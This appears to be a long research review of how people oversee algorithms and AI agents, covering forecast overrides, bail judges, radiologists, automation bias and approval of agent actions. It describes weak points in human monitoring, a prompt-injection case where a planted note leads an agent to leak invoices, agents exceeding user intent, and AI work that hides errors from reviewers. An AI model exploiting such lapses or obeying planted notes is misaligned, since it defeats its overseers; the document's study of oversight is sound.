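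Larger changes were more often in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. At the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) also compared large changes with small ones. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, a summary of the research, reports that large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or reduced it. It suggests that planners make large changes only when they have a very good reason, because doing so takes some nerve.

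A company could save time by asking planners to change a forecast only when they have a specific reason. Banning small changes might not work, because planners could respond by making bigger ones.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007) found that experts' changes reduced forecast errors by 3.6% on average, a small improvement given the number of meetings involved, but increased errors at the retailer in the study.

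Even some of the successful changes may only have made up for poor software. When the retailer's planners lowered forecasts, the median error fell from 25.0% to 20.9%. Using the previous week's sales as the forecast would have given an error of 14.7%. The retailer would have gained more from better software than it did from these overrides.

Later evidence is similar. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. In a talk about this research, Fildes and Goodwin noted that planners sometimes change a forecast because the previous one was badly wrong. The software usually has the same sales figures, so planners who do this are often counting the same information twice.

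### When nobody sees the other outcome

A retailer finds out how much washing powder it sold no matter which forecast it used. In other fields, people see the outcome only for the option they chose. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court.

When a judge detains defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing, court records look the same whether the judge was right or wrong, because no one observes whether those defendants would have appeared in court. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge releases 80 of them, 8 of whom fail to appear. If none of the 20 detained defendants would have failed to appear, the judge detained the wrong people, and releasing everyone would have lowered the failure-to-appear rate from 10% to 8%. If 10 of the 20 would have failed to appear, the judge chose well, because releasing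 everyone would have raised the rate to 18%.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids this problem. It studies 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, which they could override. By law, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime before trial.

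The judge assigned to a case was effectively random once the researchers accounted for the time and shift. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate that share for all defendants, including those whom judges had detained.

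They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking and only wanted to release more people than it recommended would do exactly as well as the rule.

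### How many judges beat the algorithm

The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. At the same release rates, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

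Among the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If this court had released every defendant, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. The judges were therefore detaining some of the wrong people.

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The exact share is uncertain, because that is only around six people and the standard error is six percentage points. But the differences between judges seem to be real, because judges who did worse than others in the first half of their cases also tended to do worse in the second half.

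The better judges overrode predictions about as often as the others, and they treated the facts in the risk score in much the same way. Experience, gender, race and political party did not predict who did well, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

To find out how the better and weaker judges differed, Angelova and colleagues trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The two models did about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the better judges had useful information the algorithm lacked, while the weaker ones mostly added noise. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers had sorted the judges by their results. The similarity in how the two groups used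 the facts available to the algorithm is more informative.

The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. How they habitually weighed the facts the algorithm used explained 0.7 points of this gap, and including other facts from the case report raised the explained total to 1.0 points, though both estimates are imprecise. Most of the gap therefore came from decisions that did not follow a consistent pattern.

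One source of inconsistency was news about other defendants. When an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey about setting bail, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

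These judges had few opportunities to learn anything new. They usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Someone who spends an hour with a defendant might find more facts that the prediction missed and that justify overriding it.

More public attention didn't improve judges' results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed.

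### Hiring

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that began using an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The companies mainly wanted people who would stay, since the median worker left after 99 days and had spent some of that time in paid training. Introducing the test increased how long people stayed by about 25%.

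The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies. The average rate was 22%, but it varied a great deal among managers.

Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time, even compared with other managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

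Hiring has the same measurement problem as bail, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But some applicants whom managers passed over were hired in a later month, so the researchers could compare how long they stayed with how long the people hired ahead of them did. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicant, although this estimate is imprecise. When managers had hired a red applicant first, the green and yellow applicants they passed over stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red one.

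For about a quarter of hires, the researchers also had data on output per hour. They found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers, so these managers don't seem to have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster.

The main weakness is that the data did not include job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow applicant, the data would wrongly count that hire as an exception. The result held in months with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

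The result also compares managers with one another, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers may have more useful knowledge when hiring for complex jobs. They cite research on scientific funding in which reviewers' judgement added information missing from applicants' CVs and other measures.

### Why radiologists did not benefit from AI

The studies of judges and managers had to infer what people knew. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) controlled what participants knew. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, had seen only the X-ray, so the history, which included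 the doctor's notes and laboratory results, gave the radiologists information the AI lacked.

Most of the conditions had no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. The researchers instead compared the answers with the average judgement of five chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' error by 4%. The specialists had seen the history too, which may account for some of the improvement. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve accuracy on average, even though the radiologists moved their estimates closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

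To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources. *Odds* compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 67% is odds of 2 to 1. In simplified form, the model that fitted best was:

odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)^0.88 × (evidence from the AI)^0.26

The evidence from the AI is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who combined this evidence correctly with their own would give both full weight (an exponent of 1) and count only what the AI added to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

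Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1. The AI has detected the same shadow, which by itself would triple the odds. If the AI detected nothing else, its prediction adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 2 to 1, or 67%. Counting the shadow twice gives odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. The exponents above give about 71%.

In this example, giving the AI too little weight partly offsets the radiologist's error of counting the shadow twice. Simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their diagnoses worse.

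Double counting can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and an AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. By itself, that prediction is a reason to worry. But if the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow, and the AI usually gives such images 60%, a prediction of 30% should be reassuring. In the experiment, treating the two readings as independent implied a change in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

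This explains why a person can fail to benefit from a prediction that contains useful information. It also led Agarwal and colleagues to conclude that either a radiologist or the AI should usually decide alone.

### When overrides do catch errors

Some professionals notice when a model has gone wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A risk score helped them decide which calls to investigate, but a technical fault sometimes caused the system to display the wrong score. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

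This is good evidence that people can catch faulty scores in real work. The workers probably noticed that the score didn't fit what they had learned about the family. But catching a miscalculated score is easier than improving on a correct one. Even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it more often doesn't prove that the workers made better decisions for the children.

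Doctors also show signs of useful expertise. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication, possibly because the doctors knew when a guideline did not apply. But Angelova and colleagues also cite a study that found no measurable justification for most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat.

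An organisation can use this evidence to decide what an override should require. It could ask a planner to name the cancelled order, or a judge to state the fact that the score leaves out. If the same reason comes up often and proves accurate, developers can add it to the model. People should continue to handle exceptions that are too rare to be worth modelling.

### What changes with newer AI

All the models in these studies are simple by current standards, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to generative AI. Judges would probably not compare any better with a stronger model. When Angelova and colleagues compared them with a more sophisticated algorithm that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

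Language models can also read much of the information that only the expert used to have. If a model has read the patient's notes, the doctor's only extra information is what nobody wrote down, such as how the patient looked or what they were reluctant to say. Written test cases leave this out, so they may understate what a doctor could add in a clinic.

The radiologists' results resemble those of the 2024 trial in which physicians gained little from access to a language model. But that trial's scores can't show whether the physicians gave the model too little weight, counted the same symptoms twice or asked it unhelpful questions.

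Some people may be better than others at using a prediction. In the radiology experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved on average with the AI's help. According to Agarwal and colleagues, neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicts who benefits, but in a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy benefited more.

Alternatively, the person and the AI can answer separately, and a formula can combine their answers. Zöller and colleagues did this with physicians and language models in 2025, so no physician had to judge how much the model's answer added to their own. A formula can learn from past cases how far the two sources overlap, but it can account for a "broken leg", an unusual fact that its data don't cover, only if the physician has a way to report it.

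## Why do people check some parts of a task well and others badly?

Professionals sometimes make a good prediction worse by changing it when they have nothing useful to add. Reviewers also miss errors that they could easily have corrected. Psychologists have mostly studied why people overlook things when working with factory equipment, aircraft and medical images, so many predictions about overseeing AI come from research on older machines or from experiments with simulated machines.

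### Rare errors are easy to miss

In a *visual search* experiment, people look at one image after another and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) varied how often a target appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

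Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where it was common.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects about as well as before, but they were much less willing to report one (Hedges' g = 1.80, a very large effect). This willingness fell about as much among professionals as among novices. The true drop may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest effects.

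Becoming less strict can be sensible when an AI system is nearly always right, but it is dangerous when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as in checking for cancer.

Some kinds of target are also rarer than others, and people tend to miss the rare ones more often. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A householder who often finds misread amounts in a tax tool's work could therefore still overlook the one receipt that the tool made up.

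*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same thing happens when the rare event is a mistake by an AI system. People looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes, and a simulated AI system drew a box around what it had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers varied the system's accuracy from 50% to 95%. Sometimes the box surrounded the wrong shape in an image with no T, and people only had to look inside the box to see the mistake. They almost always saw it when the system was right 50% of the time, but significantly less often when it was right 95% of the time.

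This evidence is weaker than that from the ordinary search experiments. At 95% accuracy, each person saw only two errors of this kind, and a larger follow-up with accuracies from 70% to 90% found a downward trend that was not statistically significant. People's overall accuracy also rose as the system improved, because the system made fewer errors for them to miss.

### Attention fades

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They conclude that mind-wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets. This is compatible with the shift in strictness, because someone who isn't paying attention will tend to answer that nothing is there, and so will miss targets but avoid false alarms.

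Automation also frees people to do other things, which draws their attention away from the machine. The National Academies review notes that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and outside the centre of their vision. A wrong figure in an otherwise good report is often rare, unexpected and inconspicuous.

Checking can also decline over weeks or months. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people working with AI agents, found that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. One participant described checking a few functions an agent had written, then continuing without reading the rest of the code. Some participants did not notice at the time that they were checking less.

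The best field data come from programmers, who now decide whether to accept changes that AI coding agents submit to shared software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%.

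Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got used to approving AI code, but they can't rule out that the code got better. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and better AI code would explain why approval rose only for AI code. It would also reduce the number of comments, because reviewers would find fewer faults. Approval did follow each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which favours habituation, but experience and date increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. Counting the faults that reviewers let through would be much more informative than measuring their approval rate.

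### Following the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of *commission*, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of *omission*, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on errors of commission by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

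| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with none. Some of the gap comes from right suggestions raising the scores in the first column. But the figures do show that the most experienced radiologists did only slightly better than the others when the suggestion was right, and about twice as well when it was wrong.

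Pathologists and other medical experts were much harder to mislead in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold only 67 times. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38.

The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560 cases). This understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right and cases where the expert was already wrong. Even so, forming an estimate first probably helped the experts resist wrong advice. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice misled them, although their estimates became less accurate.

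How well people check also depends on how much effort a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. A reviewer will probably accept more errors if accepting an answer takes one click but rejecting it means filling in a form.

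Omissions are often harder to catch, because the reviewer has to search everything the machine left unmarked. When the simulated system in the experiment by Matzen and colleagues missed a T, people found it less than 70% of the time at every level of system accuracy. A separate group searching without AI found about 74% of the Ts. The pattern was similar with a recent AI system in *EduPanel*, where experts caught 51% of the planted false positives and 40% of the planted false negatives.

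People who trust a system too much may search less. When the simulated system was right only half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of its errors, while those who judged its accuracy correctly did so on 85%. But missing errors could also have caused the overestimates, since anyone who missed many of them would naturally conclude that the system was accurate.

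Experiments may exaggerate automation bias because mistakes usually have no consequences for the participants. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* raises this point about its own results, in which people matching faces did far worse when the AI's prediction was wrong. A border guard might check faces more carefully than the participants did, because a mistake at the border can have serious consequences.

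### When someone has already checked

People can be less careful when someone has already checked the work, because they share responsibility with the first checker. Psychologists call this *social loafing*, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The rest saw red marks where they believed a robot arm had already found defects. In fact, the researchers had placed the marks, and the robot only moved a camera. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80 were unmarked. Students who thought they were working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those 5, while students working alone found 4.2.

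The students viewed each image through a small window that they had to move around, so the researchers knew where they had looked. Both groups searched nearly all of each image and took about the same time. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. If so, a record of which pages a reviewer opened, and for how long, is poor evidence that the reviewer checked them.

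It is less clear that shared responsibility was the cause, since both groups said they felt responsible for the task. By the time the robot missed its first defect, its partners had seen 240 images with no unmarked defects, while the students working alone had been finding them throughout. Unmarked defects were therefore very rare for the robot's partners, which could also explain the difference. The difference is also statistically uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test.

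The students working alone showed no sign of tiring. They found about 80% of the defects over the roughly 90-minute experiment, and a slightly higher share of the last five. They searched faster as they went on, so spending less time on each item doesn't necessarily mean checking it less well.

Double checking can still be worthwhile. If two inspectors each find 70% of defects and their misses are unrelated, together they find 91%, because only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested pairs of people who inspected the same images one after the other. Second inspectors spent less time searching when they could see the first inspectors' marks, but showed no sign of reduced effort when they couldn't. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone.

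Someone checking an AI system for missed problems should therefore probably search before seeing what it has marked. This takes longer, and the pairs who worked without shared marks also raised more false alarms than people working alone. If the AI's main fault is marking problems that aren't there, showing the reviewer its marks is quicker.

### The hardest work with the least practice

Bainbridge objected to leaving abnormal conditions to the operator partly because automation erodes the operator's skill. The operator has to take over when things go wrong, which is when the work is hardest, but gets less practice because the machine does the ordinary work. As the National Academies review summarises the argument, more advanced automation makes the operator's contribution more crucial but makes the operator less likely to still have the skill.

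How much this matters seems to depend on which stage of the work a machine takes over. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Experiments | While the automation worked | After it broke down |
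| --- | --- | --- |
| All that measured it | 0.51 | −0.34 |
| Those that compared automating information with automating decisions | 0.68 | −0.90 |

People performed better with more automation while everything worked, but worse when they suddenly had to do the task themselves. The harm was greatest when the machine chose what to do as well as collecting and analysing information. In the hospital example from the four-stage model, this suggests that doctors would cope better with losing a tool that only highlights suspicious regions than with losing one that also decides who needs treatment.

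The −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, since the others in that group did not measure performance after a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that findings like these can predict what people will do in complex real work. And a breakdown is usually obvious, whereas an AI system that gives a wrong answer keeps running normally. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a person can take over from an AI system than of whether that person will notice its mistakes.

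Regular practice is one possible remedy. The National Academies review cites research in which people who sometimes did an automated task by hand stayed more engaged and kept more of their skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends the same practice for people who oversee AI agents, and also recommends moving them between assisted and unassisted work. This seems sensible, though an organisation would have to give up some of the time the AI saves.

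### Parts that are easier to check than to do

Finding a cheap flight with two suitable connections may take an hour, but anyone can check the times and the price in a minute. To check an essay's mark, however, the reviewer more or less has to mark the essay again.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer that the AI was likely to grade too generously.

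Ease of checking also affects whether an AI's explanation is useful. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. For instance, the householder can look up the rule behind a deduction if the tax tool quotes it, but not if the tool only gives a confident paragraph about why the deduction is reasonable.

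Mathematics has the clearest division between what a machine can check and what a person has to. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software then checks that every step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to search the proof for a faulty step. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean.

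A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. The statement depends on definitions of 3-SAT, of a computer program and of the time it takes. Suppose someone had accidentally defined time so that a single step could do an unlimited amount of calculation. A fast method for 3-SAT would then be easy to find, and the software would accept a proof that it worked, because the proof would be valid under that definition. But the result would not apply to real computers. To catch such errors, a person has to read the definitions and the final statement, which takes expertise but is far less work than checking the whole proof.

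Most work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do research that is hard to verify, human reviewers are unlikely to catch the errors. One reason is that developers train these systems on human approval, which rewards work that looks correct, even if it contains well-hidden mistakes. The errors may also differ from those people make, so reviewers won't know what to look for. These arguments about future systems are plausible, but they don't measure how many errors reviewers miss.

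### What makes a component easy to check

People seem to check best when errors are common enough to expect, the evidence is visible, they find out about errors they missed, and they know something that doesn't come from the AI. Some of these conditions are better supported than others.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. Visible evidence helped the person, who often caught problems that showed up in plots of the results or needed scientific judgement. The agents often caught problems in code and logs. At one point the person said the team had not collected any data yet, and the lead agent corrected this from the files on disk. Three experiments are too few to give reliable rates, but the division makes sense because a physically impossible result can be obvious on a graph without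 being visible in a log.

Showing people the evidence may not be enough for them to check it accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read an AI agent's record of its steps missed small but important errors. A clearer display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

Caruso and colleagues found that people became even less willing to report rare targets when they learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested mixing in images with known targets and giving feedback on those. People then missed fewer rare targets, although the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target the researchers had added. A reviewer probably learns more from hearing about missed errors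 than from repeated messages that the AI was right.

| Feature | Evidence from older or simulated systems | Evidence from current AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors are common | Strong for visual search, weaker for a machine's mistakes | Reviewers approve more AI code over time, but the code may have improved |
| Evidence is visible | People reject a wrong mark more easily than they find a missing one | Similar results for teaching videos, and a few cases from X-ray experiments |
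| Reviewers learn of missed errors | Feedback on known targets helps, at least for similar targets | Little direct evidence |
| Reviewers have independent knowledge | Experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions better | People's errors overlap less with a model's than another model's do |

The findings on shared responsibility and on automating decisions also come from older or simulated machines. They could differ for an AI system that can answer a reviewer's questions or point out its own doubtful steps.

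## Which steps of an AI agent's work should a person review?

An AI agent works in a loop. It chooses a step, carries it out with a tool (such as running a command or opening a web page), looks at the result and chooses the next step, until it reports that the task is done. A person can review the plan before the agent starts, approve its actions one by one, read the record of its work afterwards, or check only the final result.

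Suppose a family asks an agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would save them money. The plan may be sound, but the agent can't find the price of a child's ticket, so it guesses one. A person who approved the plan couldn't have foreseen the guess, and the final answer looks plausible to anyone who reads only that. The guess is visible in the record of the agent's work, but among dozens of other steps.

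### Approving each action

Many agents ask for permission before taking an action that could change something. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests deserved refusal, so this rate doesn't show that users are careless.

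To find out whether people notice harmful actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the commands to an automatic classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The published counts are enough to fill in the overlap:

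| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the classifier's 116 misses. If they had reviewed everything it allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the evidence that attention fades. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command, so the testers who had seen 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

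Anthropic was assessing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers had no projects at risk, so they might have been less careful than people protecting their own work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so we can't calculate their false override rate.

The classifier did slightly worse in an earlier test on real work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

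Few users seem to do that. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which mode to work in and another AI model judged the harm.

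Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on). That may be good advice, but the experiment gives little reason to think an ordinary permission request is enough to make people review those changes well.

### What a permission request leaves out

An agent's request for approval often lacks the information a person needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

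An agent's request for approval can be misleading even when it describes the action fully, because the harm may come from an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

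They had 80 volunteers approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
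| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

People given more information refused many more harmful requests and only slightly more harmless ones, so they weren't just becoming stricter. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the exact details of the action helped about as much as the instructions and log. The summary's extra benefit is uncertain, since the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The summary also didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display.

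Harmful requests are much rarer in real use. If 1 in 100 were harmful and these rates stayed the same, a reviewer with the best display would stop about 8 of the 10 harmful actions in every 1,000 requests and refuse about 140 harmless ones. Reviewers would probably also become more lenient, as people do when searching for rare targets. So a good display doesn't justify asking a person to review every action.

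### Reviewing plans and interrupting the agent

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than individual commands. That is plausible, because a plan comes at a natural pause and describes the work in ordinary language. But users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of something to add. Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans contained errors, or how many faulty plans users accepted, so the 39% figure doesn't show how often users catch faulty plans.

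Preferences are still a good reason to show people the plan, because the agent can't always know them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code most often stopped work to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while users most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In both cases the person could contribute something the agent lacked, as in the studies of successful overrides.

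Approving a plan can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites a 2025 study by He and others in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they review fewer individual actions. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range, they also interrupt it more often, from 5% of turns (stretches of work between user messages) to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving every step to intervening when something needs attention. The Decoder, a technology news site, found the rise in interruptions less impressive.

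Part of the rise in interruptions is expected, because someone who approves each action can refuse it, so they have less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. For example, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures show that experienced users remain involved, but not whether they step in at the right moments.

Claude also asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful if it asks about the right things, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not.

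### Checking before errors spread

It can also help to check partway through a task, since one early mistake may spoil everything after it. Suppose each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of going wrong, independently of the others. The agent will complete all 20 correctly only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). If a person checks after every fifth step, a mistake means repeating at most five steps, rather than up to 20 if they check only at the end. But each check takes time, so checking after every step may be slower than doing the job by hand.

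In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modeled this trade-off. They first watched eight people supervise agents. These people typically checked whether the work was right, searched the steps from the beginning to find the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo what followed. The model adds up the expected time for these four activities and places the checks to minimize the total.

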